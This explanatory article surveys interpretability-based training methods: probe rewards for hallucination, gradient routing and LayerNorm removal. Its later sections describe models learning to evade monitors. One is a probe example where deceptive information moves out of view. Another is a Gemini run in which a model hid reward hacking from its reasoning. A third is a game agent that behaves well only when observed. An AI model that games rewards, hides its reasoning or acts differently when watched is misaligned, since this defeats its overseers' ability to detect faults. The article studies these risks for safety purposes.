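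Goodfire concedes that developers could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as by rewriting the solutions in plain English. But they would have to notice the problem first. The same text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So", and few developers would think to rewrite those parts. Intentional design could reveal such side effects one example at a time, without new data.

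However, a developer can only choose among the lessons that the dictionary shows. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 left out information the model was using, and a lesson that depended on such information wouldn't appear. Labels may also become wrong as training changes the network. Goodfire accepts that its ability to interpret models limits its ability to design them, and says its current techniques work mostly on fairly simple behaviours.

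Goodfire argues that its plan is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson because it would spend more computation on backpropagation, which it considers the most general part of training, rather than write networks by hand or build in human rules of thumb. This is reasonable if computers do most of the work of deciding which lessons a network should learn. If people have to decide, they could overrate their own knowledge, as chess programmers did. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. A good test would be whether the benefit of intentional design grows with model size.

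### A probe as a source of reward

Goodfire's most detailed evidence concerns *hallucinations*, false claims that a language model presents as facts. Checking facts is slow and expensive, but a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is likely to be true. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used that information to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google:

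1. Gemma writes a long answer to a factual question. One probe picks out the individual claims, and a second estimates the probability that each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, Gemma receives a separate prompt that asks it to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the response. Another probe uses the copy's activations to estimate whether the response dealt with the mistake properly.
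4. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance, which the original Gemma also provides.

The probe reads a frozen copy of the model so that the reward is harder to game. If it read the activations of the model being trained, training could raise the reward by changing how the model represents a false claim, even if the model kept making that claim. The frozen copy's activations change only when the text does. Training could still produce misleading text that scores well on the probe.

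The probes were trained on claims and corrections that Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled with the help of web searches. Using Gemini for the first 300 steps of training would have cost an estimated $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

The complete system, which picks the best of 32 possible corrections, reduced hallucinations by 58 percent:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
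|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with existing false claims | 13 |

Only the first row measures what the model does on its own after training. The same monitor and inserted corrections produced a reduction of roughly 31 percent in Gemma without this training, so more than half of the headline figure doesn't depend on changing the model's weights. The monitor also missed 44 percent of the trained model's false claims.

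The improvement seems to be real, though. A model could hallucinate less by saying less, but the trained Gemma made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The probes also worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, which suggests training had not taught Gemma to disguise its activations.

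The grading is the weakest part of the evidence. Prasad and colleagues used Gemini both to label the probes' training data and to judge the results, so any consistent mistake by Gemini would affect both. They checked many of the judgements by hand to guard against this.

### Confining knowledge to one part of a network

*Gradient routing*, the method of Cloud and colleagues, lets developers decide where in a network a model stores what it learns. In its simplest form, the change to a weight w after a training example x is

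Δw = −η × m × (∂L/∂w).

Here ∂L/∂w is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight w, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Ordinary training uses m = 1 everywhere. With gradient routing, m is 1 if the developer wants training on x to change that part of the network, and 0 if not.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the picture from them. During training, they let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers, and 5 to 9 only the last 16. A second network, given only the last 16, could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every lower digit. The team didn't have to work out afterwards what each half represented, because they had decided it in advance.

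Developers don't need to label everything they want to confine. In a language model, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one position in the activations, and that position also came to represent related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this effect *absorption*. Once part of a network has learned something useful about a subject, the model uses that part for related text too, which reduces the pressure during training to learn the same thing elsewhere.

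Confining dangerous knowledge to known parts of a network could help developers remove it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with biology, using a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, and biology articles could change only these parts. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model would learn to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

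The finished model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles, because articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology, and the reserved parts had absorbed much of it. On other subjects, it performed as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5 percent less computing power. Weight-sparse models, by comparison, need 100 times as much computing power to match an ordinary model.

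The knowledge was also hard to restore. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost, whereas a model put through a common forgetting procedure after training needed only 13 million. Leaving biology and all the neighbouring subjects out of the training data worked equally well by this measure, but with routing the model can still learn those subjects.

In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model trained with a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from this unlabeled text as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, which is encouraging, though the largest model in this comparison had only 64 million parameters. All these models were too small for meaningful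 tests of dangerous abilities.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which Shilov and colleagues had not tried. Its method freezes the attention heads and other shared parts of an existing model, and adjusts only the experts and the routers that choose between them. Hazardous text can change only a few designated experts, which a developer can later remove. These experts stay off while the model processes general text, which changes only the original experts.

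With gradient routing, people can learn where a model stores some of its knowledge, but not how the model uses it. Knowing the location is enough for a developer to delete that part of the model or monitor when it becomes active. The method would be less useful to an auditor looking for a fault that nobody has thought of, because the developer has to supply at least some examples of whatever it is supposed to confine.

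### Removing layer normalisation

Another option is to train a model as usual and then simplify it. Layer normalisation makes training more stable but also makes transformers harder to analyse. It computes

LN(x) = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ is the average of the activations x, σ is their standard deviation (a measure of how spread out they are), and γ and β are learned constants. The trouble comes from σ, which depends on all the activations at once. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score for "Paris" before normalisation. If σ is 2, the head contributes 1.5. If a researcher removes some other head and σ falls to 1.5, the first head suddenly contributes 2, although it is doing exactly what it did before.

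In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced σ, the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, with a fixed average in all four sizes of GPT-2. Replacing it everywhere at once ruined the models, so they replaced it one place at a time and trained the model a little more after each change so it could recover. In the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss rose by only about 0.03.

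Researchers often use a shortcut to estimate how much each attention head directly contributes to the next word. In the smallest GPT-2, this estimate was off by about half the true effect on average, and removing layer normalisation eliminated the error. Baroni and colleagues had expected a similar gain for *attribution patching*, a quick way to estimate the effect of copying activations from one run to another, but it was no more accurate than before. Other parts of the transformer must be causing most of its errors.

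The simplified models were also too confident in their predictions. On one large collection of text, the biggest model did so badly on a few unusual passages that its average loss rose from about 2.4 to 130. The procedure was unstable and needed much expensive tuning for the larger models, so it may be hard to apply to a frontier model. Unless the developer deploys the simplified version, researchers are again studying a close but inexact stand-in for the original.

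### Will the model learn to fool the tools?

Removing layer normalisation doesn't reward a model for looking good when examined with an interpretability tool, but some other methods do. Olah and his co-authors warned of this danger in 2018.

A probe with two inputs shows how this could happen. Suppose it detects deception by computing w · h, where w = (1, 0) and h is the model's activations. When the model is being deceptive, h = (4, 0) and the probe reads 4. Training that penalises high readings might make the model less deceptive, but it might instead move the same information to the second position, so that h = (0, 4) and the probe reads 0. If later layers learn to use the information there, the model will be as deceptive as before, and the developer will no longer be able to detect the deception with this probe.

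In October 2026, Google reported something similar with written reasoning. Developers sometimes penalise *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which such a penalty accidentally also applied to the model's reasoning, and gives this as an example of why Google doesn't normally penalise a model's reasoning.

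*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less common in the reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning might therefore have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change.

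The run was small, didn't contribute to any released model, and involved text rather than activations. A model can easily leave a word out of its reasoning, but rearranging activations that later layers depend on may be harder. The run is still a better guide to the danger than Goodfire's hallucination experiment, because hacking earned the model a higher score and so gave it an incentive to hide something. Gemma had no comparable incentive to make false claims, so learning to correct its mistakes may have been the easiest way to earn the reward. Prasad and colleagues say this could change with further training.

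Gradient routing largely avoids the problem because it adds no penalty for the model to evade. Cloud and colleagues illustrated this with a simple game where an agent should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainers could see which one it reached only some of the time, and the agent could tell when. Under ordinary rewards and penalties, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when it was observed and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise. With gradient routing, the trainers confined the two behaviours to different parts of the network and then used only the part responsible for going to diamonds. This worked even when they could see the result just 1 percent of the time, though the game is far simpler than anything a language model does.

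### Separate tools for training and testing

Goodfire's other answer to the objection is to train a model with one set of tools and test it with another. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders might be suitable. A developer needs to test the finished model only once before deployment, so it can use slower methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model's internals.

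Whether this works depends on how many faults both sets of tools miss. Suppose a model would develop 100 faults, and the training tools detect 90 of them, which training actually removes. The training tools miss all ten that remain. If the test tools miss a tenth of all faults for unrelated reasons, they should find about nine of those ten, but if they miss the same faults as the training tools, they will find none. In both cases, each set detects 90 percent of the faults in an ordinary model, so testing each tool on ordinary models would not reveal the difference.

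Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far all make similar assumptions about how a network represents its features, and that a model might learn to represent something in a way none of them can detect. It has more hope for AI systems that learn to interpret activations without those assumptions, but it calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier training run.

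Developers could also spoil the test by using it too often. If they retrain a model each time it fails and release the first version that passes, they are in effect using the test as a training tool, selecting for models that pass whether or not the fault is gone.

Researchers could find out more by planting a fault that helps a model earn reward, such as reward hacking, and then training against one set of tools until those tools no longer detect it. A second team, using only the other set, would try to tell these models apart from models that never had the fault. Because the researchers planted the fault, they could test the model's behaviour to see whether it was still there. If the second team kept finding the surviving faults as training continued and the models grew, that would be good evidence for Goodfire's plan. If the second set of tools stopped working soon after the first, developers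 would do better to keep interpretability out of the reward and use it only for audits.
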